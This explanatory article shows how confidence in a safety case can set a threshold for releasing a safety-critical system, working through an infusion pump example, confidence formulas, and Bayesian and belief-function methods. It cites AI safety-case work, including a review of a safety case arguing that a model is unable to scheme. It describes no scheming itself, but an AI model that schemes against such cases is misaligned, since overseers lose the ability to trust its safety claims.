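# Using Confidence in a Safety Case to Decide Whether to Release a Safety-Critical System

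## The safety case and the decision it supports

A safety case is a documented argument, with its evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use in a defined environment. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write safety cases, and so do the makers of military equipment, cars and some medical devices. The people who read them usually have a decision to make. Weinstock, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Using Assurance Cases for a Go/No-Go Decision*, put releasing a system first on their list of the decisions that such documents support, ahead of checking a contract or approving further development. (The field also speaks of "assurance cases", a wider term that covers security and other properties as well as safety.)

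The word "acceptably" is needed because nobody can show that a system will never do harm. Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, explains in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003) that the aim is to convince somebody that the system is safe enough by some notion of tolerable risk. The defined use and environment matter just as much. Kelly invites readers to try arguing that an ordinary house brick is safe, which depends on what somebody does with it.

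### What a safety case contains

Most safety cases first describe the system and the limits of its use, then list its hazards, the states or events that could lead to harm. For each hazard, they describe the controls and estimate the risk that remains. Controls are the parts of the design or operating procedures that remove the hazard, make it rarer or make it less harmful. The safety case then presents the analyses and test results, along with an account of how the organisation developed the system and manages safety.

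All this material still needs an argument to connect it. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides the case into a claim about the system, evidence about its design and behaviour, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. Subclaims support the main safety claim, and each subclaim rests on further subclaims or on evidence. Kelly, who had reviewed a number of safety cases, notes that a document titled "Safety Case" may not contain one. He found that authors often neglected the argument, supplying hundreds of pages of failure analysis without explaining how it bore on safety.

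A small example makes the parts easier to see. Ayoub, Chang and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments*, used it to demonstrate a way of scoring arguments. Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, later reworked it with just two hazards:

- **Main safety claim:** the design eliminates or sufficiently controls all identified hazards.
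  - **Subclaim 1:** the design eliminates hazard 1. *Evidence:* formal verification results.
  - **Subclaim 2:** the probability of hazard 2 is below one in a million. *Evidence:* a fault tree analysis and test results.

The published example doesn't identify the system, but it could be an infusion pump, the bedside machine that feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate. Hazard 1 might then be the software commanding a dose above the programmed limit. The engineers design the software so that it cannot do this and support the subclaim with formal verification, a mathematical proof that the program meets its written specification.

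Hazard 2 might be a mechanical fault that lets the drug run freely. Parts break, so the engineers claim only that the hazard is rare enough. A fault tree analysis works backwards from the hazard to the combinations of component failures that could cause it, and calculates the hazard's probability from the probabilities of those failures. Testing checks how the real device behaves. The example's limit for catastrophic hazards is one in a million. Ayoub and colleagues do not say whether this is per hour, per use or per lifetime, which a real safety case would have to specify.

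The main safety claim covers only the *identified* hazards, so it gives little assurance if the engineers missed a hazard. "The list of hazards is complete" is therefore a sideclaim, a condition that must hold for the two subclaims to justify the main safety claim. The formal verification also needs a sideclaim that the specification is correct, because a program can meet a specification that is wrong.

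Engineers often draw arguments like this one as boxes and arrows in Goal Structuring Notation. The diagram alone does not prove that the system is safe. Under the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), maintained by a working group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, the author asserts the main safety claim and the reader decides whether the support is adequate. More work by the author cannot remove all doubt, because nobody can test every path through software of even moderate size or know everything about the environment in which a system will run. Rushby calls these arguments inductive, meaning that the evidence can support the claim strongly without proving it.

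### Why Britain moved away from detailed rules

For much of the industrial era, governments regulated dangerous technology with specific rules. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery, blocked the only shaft and left 204 miners to suffocate. Rushby recounts that Britain then required every seam in a mine to have at least two shafts or outlets. A rule like this is clear and addresses a real danger, but it covers only the kind of accident that prompted it, so governments have to write another rule when a different kind occurs.

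By 1970 Britain had nine main groups of workplace safety statutes, with nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules, and about 1,000 people a year were still dying at work. A committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, reviewed the system and reported in 1972 that there was "too much law of the wrong type". *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) explains why the committee thought so. A new regulation took an average of five years to get from first draft into force, and one took fifteen, so the rules lagged behind the technology. In five out of six accidents that employers reported under the Factories Act, nobody had broken a specific rule, which suggests that even perfect compliance would not have prevented most of them. The committee also thought that so many detailed rules made people apathetic, because they came to see safety as the job of outside rule-makers and inspectors.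 It wanted the primary responsibility for safety to lie with those who create the risks and those who work with them.

The Health and Safety at Work Act followed in 1974. When the law sets goals instead of listing every precaution, an operator has to explain why its precautions are enough, and a safety case is one way to do that. Britain's nuclear industry had been writing safety cases since the 1950s. Other industries adopted them in response to disasters, including the 1974 accident at the Flixborough chemical plant, which killed 28 people, and the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167. Rushby reports that within a decade of the offshore industry adopting safety cases, its reportable accidents in Britain had fallen by more than 75 per cent. This is a before-and-after comparison, so it can't separate the effect of safety cases from everything else that changed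 after Piper Alpha.

Early safety cases were mostly narrative. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design whose shutdown system relied on computers, and the engineers had no good way to fit computers into the kind of safety case they knew how to write. So they required an explicit argument for why the evidence met the safety goals.

The new approach gave developers more freedom but made their work harder to check. An inspector has to judge whether the reasoning in a safety case is good enough, instead of checking whether a mine has the two shafts that a rulebook requires.

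### Risk, confidence and the decision to release

How safe a system is, how sure anybody is of that, and whether to release it are three separate questions. Risk depends on the system and its surroundings. How often the pump's valve sticks, for example, doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Confidence is an assessor's degree of belief that a claim is true, so it depends on the evidence the assessor has seen. Release is an action, and a sensible decision about it takes account of risk, confidence, and what happens if the system is not released.

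Any of these can change while the others stay the same. If the engineers run another thousand tests without a failure, confidence should rise, though the pump is as dangerous as before. If they fit a better valve, the risk may fall well before anyone has evidence of it. If a hospital has no other way to give the drug, there is more reason to release the pump, even though nobody has learned anything new about the pump itself.

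People express both risk and confidence as probabilities, which can add to the confusion between them. "Below one in a million" is a limit on risk. "We are 95 per cent sure that it is below one in a million" adds a statement of confidence, and a rule for release has to deal with both. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, describe a safety case as reasoning that supports a claim at a particular level of confidence. In practice, safety cases often leave that level unstated. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which concerns the most capable AI models, gives a typical claim: "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The claim is either true or false, and a decision-maker still has to ask how likely it is to be true.

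Suppose two companies submit infusion pumps, and their safety cases contain the same main safety claim and the same two subclaims, word for word. The makers of pump A verified the software version they ship, took component failure rates from years of service records, tested production units and paid an outside team to look for missing hazards. The makers of pump B verified an earlier version, guessed the failure rates, tested a prototype and left the hazard list to one engineer. An assessor has much less reason to believe that pump B is safe, even though its claims are identical and it might be the safer of the two.

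The published example contains a similar contrast. In the version that Ayoub and colleagues worked through, the safety case lists three hazards, but the argument deals with only two. They also supposed, among other gaps, that a reviewer believes there are three more unlisted hazards. They expected that an expert would most probably reject this argument because its uncertainty was so large relative to its support. Graydon and Holloway applied the same scoring method to a version with only hazards 1 and 2 to cover. The main safety claim and the evidence for those two hazards were the same, but this time the argument came out as acceptable.

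### Who decides, and how they can be wrong

The developer, or the company that will operate the system, writes the safety case. It also makes the first decision on release, since it can hold the system back without asking anyone. An independent assessor may then review the argument and evidence and give an opinion on whether they are sufficient. A regulator often makes the final decision, though sometimes the customer does. These roles can overlap. For example, Graydon and Holloway count customers, regulatory agencies and third parties as possible assessors.

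Whoever decides can err by releasing an unsafe system or by withholding a safe one. Britain's Royal Air Force made the first error with the Nimrod, an aircraft it lost in Afghanistan in 2006. The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case had failed to identify the design flaws that led to the loss. Ayoub and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The safety case's writers and reviewers took the aircraft's past success as a sign that it was safe, so they were highly confident even though the risk was high.

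Withholding a safe system is harder to notice than releasing an unsafe one, because the withheld system has no accidents. Britain's Ministry of Defence took delivery of eight Chinook Mk3 helicopters in 2001 but kept them in storage because of concerns about their airworthiness, according to the National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence: Chinook Mk3 Helicopters* (2008). The ministry had bought them without securing access to their software's source code. It therefore could not show that the cockpit electronics met British airworthiness standards, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009). Edward Leigh, who chaired the committee, said that the resulting shortage of helicopters in Afghanistan had increased the risk to British troops' lives.

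The ministry never had the evidence to say whether the Chinooks were safe as delivered, so they are not a clear example of a safe system being withheld. Given what the ministry knew, keeping them on the ground may well have been right. But it also put lives at risk, which a decision-maker who considers only the dangers of flying will miss.

With the same evidence, a regulator who demands more confidence will release fewer unsafe systems but withhold more safe ones. The right balance between these two errors depends on how much harm each would do. Better evidence can reduce both, but it takes time and money to collect.

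Common definitions of a safety case require a "compelling" argument but don't specify what makes one compelling, so they give a regulator little help in deciding whether to accept a system. Graydon and Holloway, who later surveyed methods for calculating confidence, explained that an authority that accepts or refuses systems based on their safety arguments would have to assess how much confidence an argument justifies, then apply some test of whether that confidence is sufficient. The regulator therefore needs to decide what that test should be.

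## What a threshold for the main safety claim must specify

Suppose a regulator will release an infusion pump once it is 99 per cent confident that the pump is safe. Two inspectors could apply this test to the same pump and disagree. One might take "safe" to mean fewer than one serious overdose per million hours of use, and the other a chance of one of less than one in a million over the pump's lifetime. One might assess the software that the makers tested, and the other the newer version that they ship. They might also disagree about whether a single bad test result should stop the release. The Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation what needs to change* reports similar disagreements between inspectors assessing the same installation, and says that regulators sometimes tell operators who want clarity that only a court can settle the point.

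### The six parts of a release rule

A complete release rule has six parts. For the pump, with invented figures, they might be:

1. The claim, with its limit and unit of exposure: the chance of a serious overdose is at most one in 100,000 per pump per year.
2. The system version and operating conditions: the current hardware with software version 4.2, on adult hospital wards, with trained nurses.
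3. The confidence required and how to measure it: an independent assessor must be at least 99.1 per cent confident that the argument is correct.
4. A minimum for each hazard: the assessor must be at least 99.8 per cent confident in every subclaim and sideclaim.
5. The effect of contrary evidence: an unexplained overdose in testing blocks release until the engineers find the cause and deal with it.
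6. Who decides, and what reopens the decision: the chief inspector decides, and looks again after a software change, an overdose in service or two years.

The unit of exposure can greatly change how strict a limit is. If 10,000 pumps run around the clock, they run for about 88 million hours a year. At a rate of one serious overdose per million hours, they would cause about 88 a year. At a rate of one in a million per pump lifetime, the same pumps would probably never cause one. The right unit depends on how the equipment works. An hourly rate suits a pump that runs all day, but an alarm that cuts off a malfunctioning pump rarely has to act. Engineers usually describe such a protective system by its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when it is needed.

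The version matters because evidence about one version may not apply to the next. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots that run on AI, recommends that the main claim identify the versions of the system and its AI model, the tasks and tools, the operating conditions, who has authority over the robot, and what risk is acceptable. It also recommends stating which changes require new validation. Otherwise, a software update can leave the regulator with a safety case for a version that is no longer in use.

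Published standards generally don't specify how much confidence a safety claim needs, according to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. IEC 61508, a widely used standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four bands by their probability of failure but doesn't specify how sure an assessor must be that a system belongs in its band. It does require 70 per cent confidence in some hardware failure data, as Bloomfield and colleagues point out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports a similar gap in the AI developer's case, which contained no analysis of how much confidence its claims needed.

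The rule must also specify whether its threshold applies to a statistical result or to the assessor's overall belief, because the two can differ. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot that performs four unsafe actions in 1,500 trials. Standard statistical methods give a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of 0.61 per cent on its rate of unsafe actions, which is below the limit of 1 per cent. This calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use, and an assessor who doubts that should be less confident than the calculation alone would justify.

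Some assessors prefer not to use percentages. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, warn that probabilities can suggest more precision than anyone's knowledge supports. They call a claim true or false only if the evidence points clearly one way and comes from sources and methods the assessor trusts, or if someone can reliably control whether the claim holds. Otherwise the claim is "uncertain". This can serve as a test of whether a claim has enough support, but it doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do.

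A minimum confidence for each hazard stops strong evidence on one from hiding weak evidence on another. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, describe a calculation for hazards that don't overlap, which weights confidence in each subclaim by its share of the total concern. Suppose that software overdoses account for 90 per cent of the concern about the pump and the mechanical fault accounts for the other 10 per cent. If the assessor is 99.9 per cent confident that the design prevents the overdoses but only 50 per cent confident that it prevents the mechanical fault, the weighted average is still about 95 per cent.

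The regulator can set the minimum by adding up doubts, where doubt is 100 per cent minus confidence. The doubt that an argument contributes to its main claim is at most the sum of the doubts about its parts, even if the parts are not independent. The pump's argument has two subclaims and two sideclaims (that the hazard list is complete and that the software specification is correct). If the assessor has at most 0.2 per cent doubt about each, the total is at most 0.8 per cent, which meets the 99.1 per cent threshold. In an argument with a hundred parts, each would need about 99.991 per cent confidence to meet the same threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend this method for general use because it gives such low confidence in large arguments, but they still find it useful for locating weak subclaims.

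The threshold needs a separate rule for contrary evidence because a bad test result can have too little effect on the calculated confidence. If the result only lowers confidence in one subclaim from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent, the pump still passes. A stricter rule treats the result as a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. Under the procedure in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, if investigators can neither refute nor confirm a defeater, the claim it challenges remains unsupported, and so does every claim above it. Bloomfield and Rushby also deal with defeaters before they calculate anything. A strict rule could let trivial doubts block every release, so it has to let the decision-maker accept some residual doubts and give reasons.

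The rule must do more than name a decision-maker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an AI developer's commitment to deploy a model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the safety case adequate. The developer gives no confidence threshold. The evaluators wanted an explicit commitment to hold back deployment, to leave the company as little discretion as possible when it decides.

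A rule also needs to cover what happens after release. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) requires licensed operators to arrange periodic reviews of their safety cases. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of AI models that anyone can download, recommends that a release memorandum define what would reopen the decision. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* suggests recording how far inside each limit the system was at release, which helps a later assessor see the system drifting towards a limit before it crosses that limit.

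### Working back from a tolerated risk

The 99.1 per cent in the pump's rule comes from asking what the risk would be if the argument were wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula:

R = P × R_ok + (1 − P) × R_not-ok

P is the assessor's confidence that the argument is correct. R_ok is the risk if the argument is correct, R_not-ok is the risk if it is wrong, and R is the overall risk. A wrong argument doesn't make the pump dangerous, since a pump can be safe for reasons its makers never understood. R_not-ok is therefore an average of the risk over everything that might be true if the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby trace this "chain of confidence" reasoning to *Dependability Assessment of Software for Safety Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2018), an International Atomic Energy Agency report on software in nuclear plants.

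Suppose the argument shows a yearly risk of 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000, but the assessor expects a risk of 10⁻², or one in 100, if the argument is wrong. The regulator will tolerate an overall risk of 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000. If the assessor is 80 per cent confident in the argument, the overall risk is 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.2 × 10⁻², or about one in 500. That is twenty times what the regulator will tolerate, and almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

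Rearranging the formula gives the confidence needed to keep the overall risk within the tolerated risk, R_tol:

P ≥ (R_not-ok − R_tol) / (R_not-ok − R_ok)

For the pump this is 0.0099 / 0.00999, or 99.1 per cent. The answer depends heavily on the risk if the argument is wrong:

| Yearly risk if the argument is wrong | Confidence required |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 99.91% |
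| Certain overdose | 99.991% |

The engineers would gain little by showing an even lower risk. If their argument showed no risk at all, the threshold would fall only from 99.1 to 99.0 per cent. They would do better to fit a separate mechanical clamp that stops the flow even if they are wrong about the rest of the pump. Confidence of 90.9 per cent would be enough if the clamp cut R_not-ok to one in 1,000. For this to work, the clamp must not depend on the same mistaken assumptions as the pump.

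In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) uses a special case of the formula, in which a system without faults never fails. He notes that early nuclear regulators seemed to assume that a protective system had faults, and so required testing to show that it would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. He calculates that if they had accepted 90 per cent confidence that it had no faults, testing to show less than one failure in 100 demands would have given the same result at much lower cost.

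The same formula applies to much larger dangers. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider a report that puts the probability of a global catastrophe at one in a billion. They suppose that the report's argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the probability of a catastrophe is one in 1,000. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

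They also collected evidence on how often experts get things wrong. One statistical model suggested that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of statistical results contained errors. Safety cases differ from journal papers, and most of those errors may have been harmless, but the figures still make it hard to believe that anyone could be 99.991 per cent confident in a single argument.

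A second argument can increase confidence in the main safety claim. If each of two independent arguments has a one in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. But if both rely on the same list of hazards, one missing hazard could make both flawed.

### Weighing an unsafe release against a needless delay

A tolerated risk takes no account of what patients lose if the hospital doesn't get the pump. Another way to set the threshold is to compare the two possible errors. Let L_unsafe be the loss from releasing an unsafe pump, and L_delay the loss from withholding a safe one. P is now the confidence that the main safety claim is true. The expected loss from release is (1 − P) × L_unsafe, and the expected loss from withholding is P × L_delay. Release is the better choice when its expected loss is no greater, which means:

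P ≥ L_unsafe / (L_unsafe + L_delay)

If an unsafe release is ten times as bad as a needless delay, the threshold for confidence in the claim is 90.9 per cent. It rises to 99.0 per cent if the release is a hundred times as bad, and to 99.9 per cent if it is a thousand times as bad. The claim is true if the argument for it is correct, but it can also be true when the argument is flawed, so confidence in the argument is a cautious estimate of confidence in the claim.

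The amount of evidence needed to meet the same threshold can vary greatly with what the decision-maker believed beforehand. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works through the hundred-to-one case for AI models. A regulator who initially thinks a model is equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable needs evidence that is a hundred times more probable if the model is acceptable than if it isn't. If the regulator starts at ten to one against the model, the evidence must be a thousand times more probable. Kaur therefore wants evaluators to publish both the ratio of losses and the starting odds.

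The people who decide may not bear the losses they weigh. Officials can expect an inquiry if they release a dangerous pump, but probably not if they withhold a safe one. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, 2025) attributes risk aversion in Britain's nuclear sector to a system that "punishes failure but cannot reward success". Officials will find the loss to patients from delay harder to ignore if it is written down.

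Tolerated risk and expected loss can give different thresholds. A regulator that wants to protect patients from excessive risk, however useful the pump is, can calculate both and apply the higher one. The regulator may also have options besides full release or rejection, such as releasing the pump to one hospital or waiting six months for more evidence, and each option has its own losses. Waiting makes most sense when new evidence could change the decision.

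### How much doubt a safety margin can cover

Engineers often deal with doubt by aiming for a much better result than they need. Something like this happened in the early 1990s, when Britain was licensing the Sizewell B nuclear plant. The reactor's emergency shutdown software had to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than 10⁻⁴, but the experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the rest of the plant showed that 10⁻³ would be enough, and the regulators accepted that figure.

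Bishop and colleagues recall that people once seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of 10⁻⁴, they could claim only 10⁻³ and treat it as the true value. Nobody could say clearly how confident the assessor was in either figure, or how confident the regulator needed to be.

Bloomfield and colleagues had worked out in 2007 when this reasoning is sound. They imagine an expert who will say only that the probability of failure is below some bound y, with a remaining doubt x. Many different beliefs fit that statement, so they take the worst. If the expert is right about the bound, the probability of failure is as high as the bound allows, which is y. If the expert is wrong, the system fails every time. The probability of failure on a randomly chosen demand is then at most:

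(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy

To support a probability of failure of 10⁻³ with a bound of 10⁻⁴, the expert must be about 99.91 per cent confident in the bound, which leaves a doubt of only about 0.0009. An expert who is 99 per cent confident, which most people would consider very sure, can support only about one failure in 100 demands, because the 1 per cent doubt alone is ten times the target.

This is the chain-of-confidence formula with R_not-ok set to 1. It becomes impractical for demanding targets. For a target failure probability of 10⁻⁵, the expert would need to be more than 99.999 per cent confident in an even stricter bound. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever express so much confidence, or that others would believe them if they did.

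The worst case is too pessimistic for most systems, since few fail every time. If the experts could show that their bound was wrong by no more than a factor of 100, the required confidence in the Sizewell-style example would drop from 99.91 to 90.9 per cent. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this kind of assumption but warn that it is harder to defend. It would need evidence that still holds when the main argument fails, such as a record of the system in service. Believing that the system is probably perfect doesn't help much, because the remaining doubt still accounts for most of the total probability of failure.

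Less extreme assumptions can also give uncomfortable results. Bloomfield and colleagues asked twelve experts to judge a safety function from a nuclear case study, gradually giving them more information and letting them discuss it. Three had serious doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90 per cent confident that its probability of failure was below one in 100. Yet the average probability of failure implied by the nine experts' beliefs was about one in 100, at the limit, because they allowed a small chance that the system was much worse. An assessor who reports only the most likely failure rate will miss the effect of that small chance.

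Later work still uses worst-case reasoning. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) considers every set of initial beliefs that fits what the expert is willing to state, updates each one with the evidence, and uses the least favourable result. The assessor doesn't have to invent detailed beliefs, and good evidence can still improve the result.

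### Disputed losses, unknown risks and legal duties

People will disagree about the losses, perhaps because they value a life or a month's delay differently. But a regulator can't avoid the judgement by refusing to put a number on it. If it sets the threshold for release at 95 per cent confidence, it is acting as though an unsafe release were 19 times as bad as a needless delay. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly argues that rough and contested estimates of the probability of disaster are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the options.

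Disagreement about how bad an unsafe release would be may not affect the decision. If some people think it is 50 times as bad as a delay and others think it is 200 times as bad, their confidence thresholds are 98.0 and 99.5 per cent. They would all release a pump at 99.7 per cent confidence and withhold one at 90 per cent. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which estimates harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks, similarly puts more weight on the structure of its calculation than on its dollar figures. It proposes replacing those figures with historical data and audits of safeguards.

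Extreme losses are harder to handle because the threshold approaches 100 per cent as L_unsafe grows, so anyone who can describe a large enough disaster could block almost any release. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that it isn't relevant to advanced AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. A regulator facing a more speculative fear still has to decide how much evidence to require before including a possible disaster in the calculation.

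R_not-ok is also hard to estimate, because nobody knows in advance how the argument might be wrong. Ord and colleagues say it is generally even harder to judge than the chance of a flaw, but find that crude estimates are enough to change how people should view some risks. A regulator can try several values, as in the table above, and see whether the decision changes. If nobody can defend a value below 1, the regulator should use 1. The system may then fail to meet the threshold, and if so, its makers need an independent safeguard that limits the harm.

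Ord and colleagues agree that a flaw in the argument could also mean that the true risk is lower than the calculated one. But when the calculated risk is already tiny, almost any other value is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this to fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could cause a disaster. Most of the remaining risk lies in the chance that the safety assessment is flawed, so a judge would learn more from examining how the assessors worked than from a calculation that puts the risk ten times lower.

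The law may require more than a low expected loss. ONR weighs the benefits and disadvantages of safety measures, along with scientific uncertainty. But British operators must also make risks as low as reasonably practicable, so a pump could meet the confidence threshold and still fail this requirement because its makers left out a cheap clamp. A study group on computers in safety-critical systems discussed a similar duty to be "as confident as reasonably practicable". This would make developers collect more evidence when it cost little, but a regulator still wouldn't know how much confidence is enough. Bishop and colleagues reported in 2011 that nobody had adopted the idea.

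Expected loss also leaves out who suffers the harm and whether they agreed to the risk. Rushby observes that public tolerance of risk bears little relation to the number of deaths. People particularly fear dangers that they didn't choose, that they can't control, and that could harm many at once. A regulator can partly account for this by giving such harms more weight in L_unsafe. Consent and fairness are harder to express as a loss, so it makes more sense to treat them as separate conditions. Even if confidence in the pump's safety reached 99.1 per cent, its makers would still have to fit the clamp, and the hospital would still have to tell patients about any unusual risk.

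## How published techniques calculate confidence from an argument

Most techniques for calculating confidence start with the evidence at the bottom of the argument. An assessor judges how well each piece of evidence supports the claim above it and records this as a number or a word. A formula combines these judgements to calculate confidence in each subclaim and, from those, in the main safety claim. Most of the techniques do not specify how much confidence is enough for release.

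Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve techniques in 2016. Five used Bayesian networks, six used theories that separate uncertainty from disbelief, and one used weighted averages. Several more have appeared since. The infusion pump's argument can be used to compare some of these techniques. Ayoub and colleagues scored formal verification's support for the claim about hazard 1 at 0.8. For hazard 2, they scored the fault tree analysis at 0.7 and the test results at 0.5.

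### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of statements, called nodes, that may be true or false. An arrow from one node to another means that the second node's probability depends on the first. Each node with arrows leading into it has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability that the node is true for every combination of true and false values of the nodes those arrows come from. Experts fill in the tables, and software does the calculations.

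Hobbs and Lloyd published an example in 2012 about whether a product's safety manual gives developers the information they need. This depends on whether the manual defines the constraints on development, the scope of the product and the system's safe state. The example puts the first two at 80 per cent and treats the third as certain, which leaves four combinations:

| Constraints defined | Scope defined | Chance of this combination | Chance that the information is available | Product |
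|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.640 |
| Yes | No | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.096 |
| No | Yes | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.064 |
| No | No | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to 0.81, so confidence in the node is 81 per cent. The full table has eight rows, and each further condition would double the number of rows. Hobbs and Lloyd therefore suggest a shortcut called "noisy-AND", in which the expert supplies one factor per condition. In this example, missing constraints multiply the confidence by 0.4 and a missing scope multiplies it by 0.6, so if both are missing the result is 0.24.

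The main attraction of a network is that it can show when two parts of an argument could fail for the same reason. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testers compare the software's output with an "oracle", a source of correct answers. Engineers derive both the software and the oracle from the same specification, so a mistake in the specification can make both wrong. In the network, arrows run from the specification to both.

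Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that the specification is 99 per cent likely to be correct. If it is, the software has a 99 per cent chance of being correct and the oracle has a 95 per cent chance. If it isn't, these chances fall to 50 and 2 per cent. Before any testing, the software is therefore 98.5 per cent likely to be correct. They also suppose that correct software always passes if the oracle is correct and passes half the time if it isn't, while faulty software passes 5 per cent of the time if the oracle is correct and 30 per cent if it isn't. Bayes' theorem then gives 99.8 per cent confidence in software that passes. Bloomfield and Rushby report 99.5 per cent, but their calculation gives faulty software a 33 per cent chance of passing, and the highest chance in their table is 30 per cent. Software that fails is still more likely than not to be correct, because the oracle is more likely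 to be at fault than the software.

They admit that these probabilities were "plucked from the air". They put more value on building the network, which makes people think about what depends on what, and on trying different numbers, which shows where the argument is weak. Here the weak point was the oracle, so they added a check on whether the specification was testable.

An argument diagram doesn't record these dependencies, so someone must work them out. Denney, Pai and Habli, in *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases* (2011), avoid most of that work by giving the network roughly the same structure as the argument. Experts list the sources of doubt and give each a level of confidence and a spread showing how sure they are of that level. Each node above is a weighted average of the nodes that feed it, and larger weights give a narrower spread. The technique reports the result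 in five bands of 20 percentage points, from "very low" to "very high".

Their example concerns a pitot probe, which measures an aircraft's airspeed. Graydon and Holloway worked out weights that nearly reproduce the published result. The correctness of the computation counts for half of the main claim, and the probe's reliability and the acceptability of the remaining gaps in the argument count for a quarter each. The result is a 64 per cent chance that confidence is "high", 23 per cent that it is "very high" and about 13 per cent that it is "medium". Bloomfield and Rushby object that this method has the complexity of a Bayesian network but lacks its main advantage, because the copied structure has no arrows for shared causes.

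### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A probability of 0.5 can mean strong evidence on both sides or no evidence. Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability theory, distinguishes these cases. The assessor divides a total of 1 between belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. The assessor might assign 0.5, 0.5 and 0 when strong evidence is evenly balanced, and would assign 0, 0 and 1 when there is no evidence.

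Ayoub and colleagues call belief "sufficiency" and disbelief "insufficiency". They give the pump's evidence these scores:

| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification (hazard 1) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fault tree analysis (hazard 2) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Test results (hazard 2) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The fault tree and the tests offer alternative support, because each bears on the same claim about hazard 2. To combine them, the method multiplies every score for one by every score for the other:

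| | Tests: belief 0.5 | Tests: disbelief 0.2 | Tests: uncertainty 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fault tree: belief 0.7** | 0.35 for | 0.14 conflict | 0.21 for |
| **Fault tree: disbelief 0.1** | 0.05 conflict | 0.02 against | 0.03 against |
| **Fault tree: uncertainty 0.2** | 0.10 for | 0.04 against | 0.06 uncertain |

Where one source is uncertain, the other decides. The cells in favour of the claim add up to 0.66, those against it to 0.09, and 0.06 remains uncertain. The method throws away the 0.19 in which the two sources contradict each other, then divides everything else by the remaining 0.81. This gives belief of 0.815, disbelief of 0.111 and uncertainty of 0.074. With b, d and u for the three scores, the formula for belief is:

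b = (b₁b₂ + b₁u₂ + u₁b₂) / (1 − b₁d₂ − d₁b₂)

The subclaims about the two hazards offer complementary support, since each covers a different part of the main safety claim, so the method takes a weighted average. With equal weights, belief in the main claim is (0.8 + 0.815) / 2 = 0.807, with disbelief of 0.106 and uncertainty of 0.087. The published rules produce these figures, but Graydon and Holloway found that they don't match the original example, apparently because Ayoub and colleagues had carried over a number from another version of it.

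Experts score the evidence, decide which kind of support each step offers, and choose the weights. Ayoub and colleagues use equal weights and do not explain how to choose weights in general.

The rule for alternative support assumes that the two sources are independent. If an assessor enters the same fault tree analysis twice, belief rises from 0.7 to 0.895 although the second entry adds no new evidence. Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge that evidence in safety arguments often isn't independent, and leave the problem to future work.

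A more recent technique has separate rules for independent and dependent evidence. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use subjective logic, which also works with belief, disbelief and uncertainty. It can derive the scores from counts of evidence. With r observations in favour, s against, and a constant that is usually 2:

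belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

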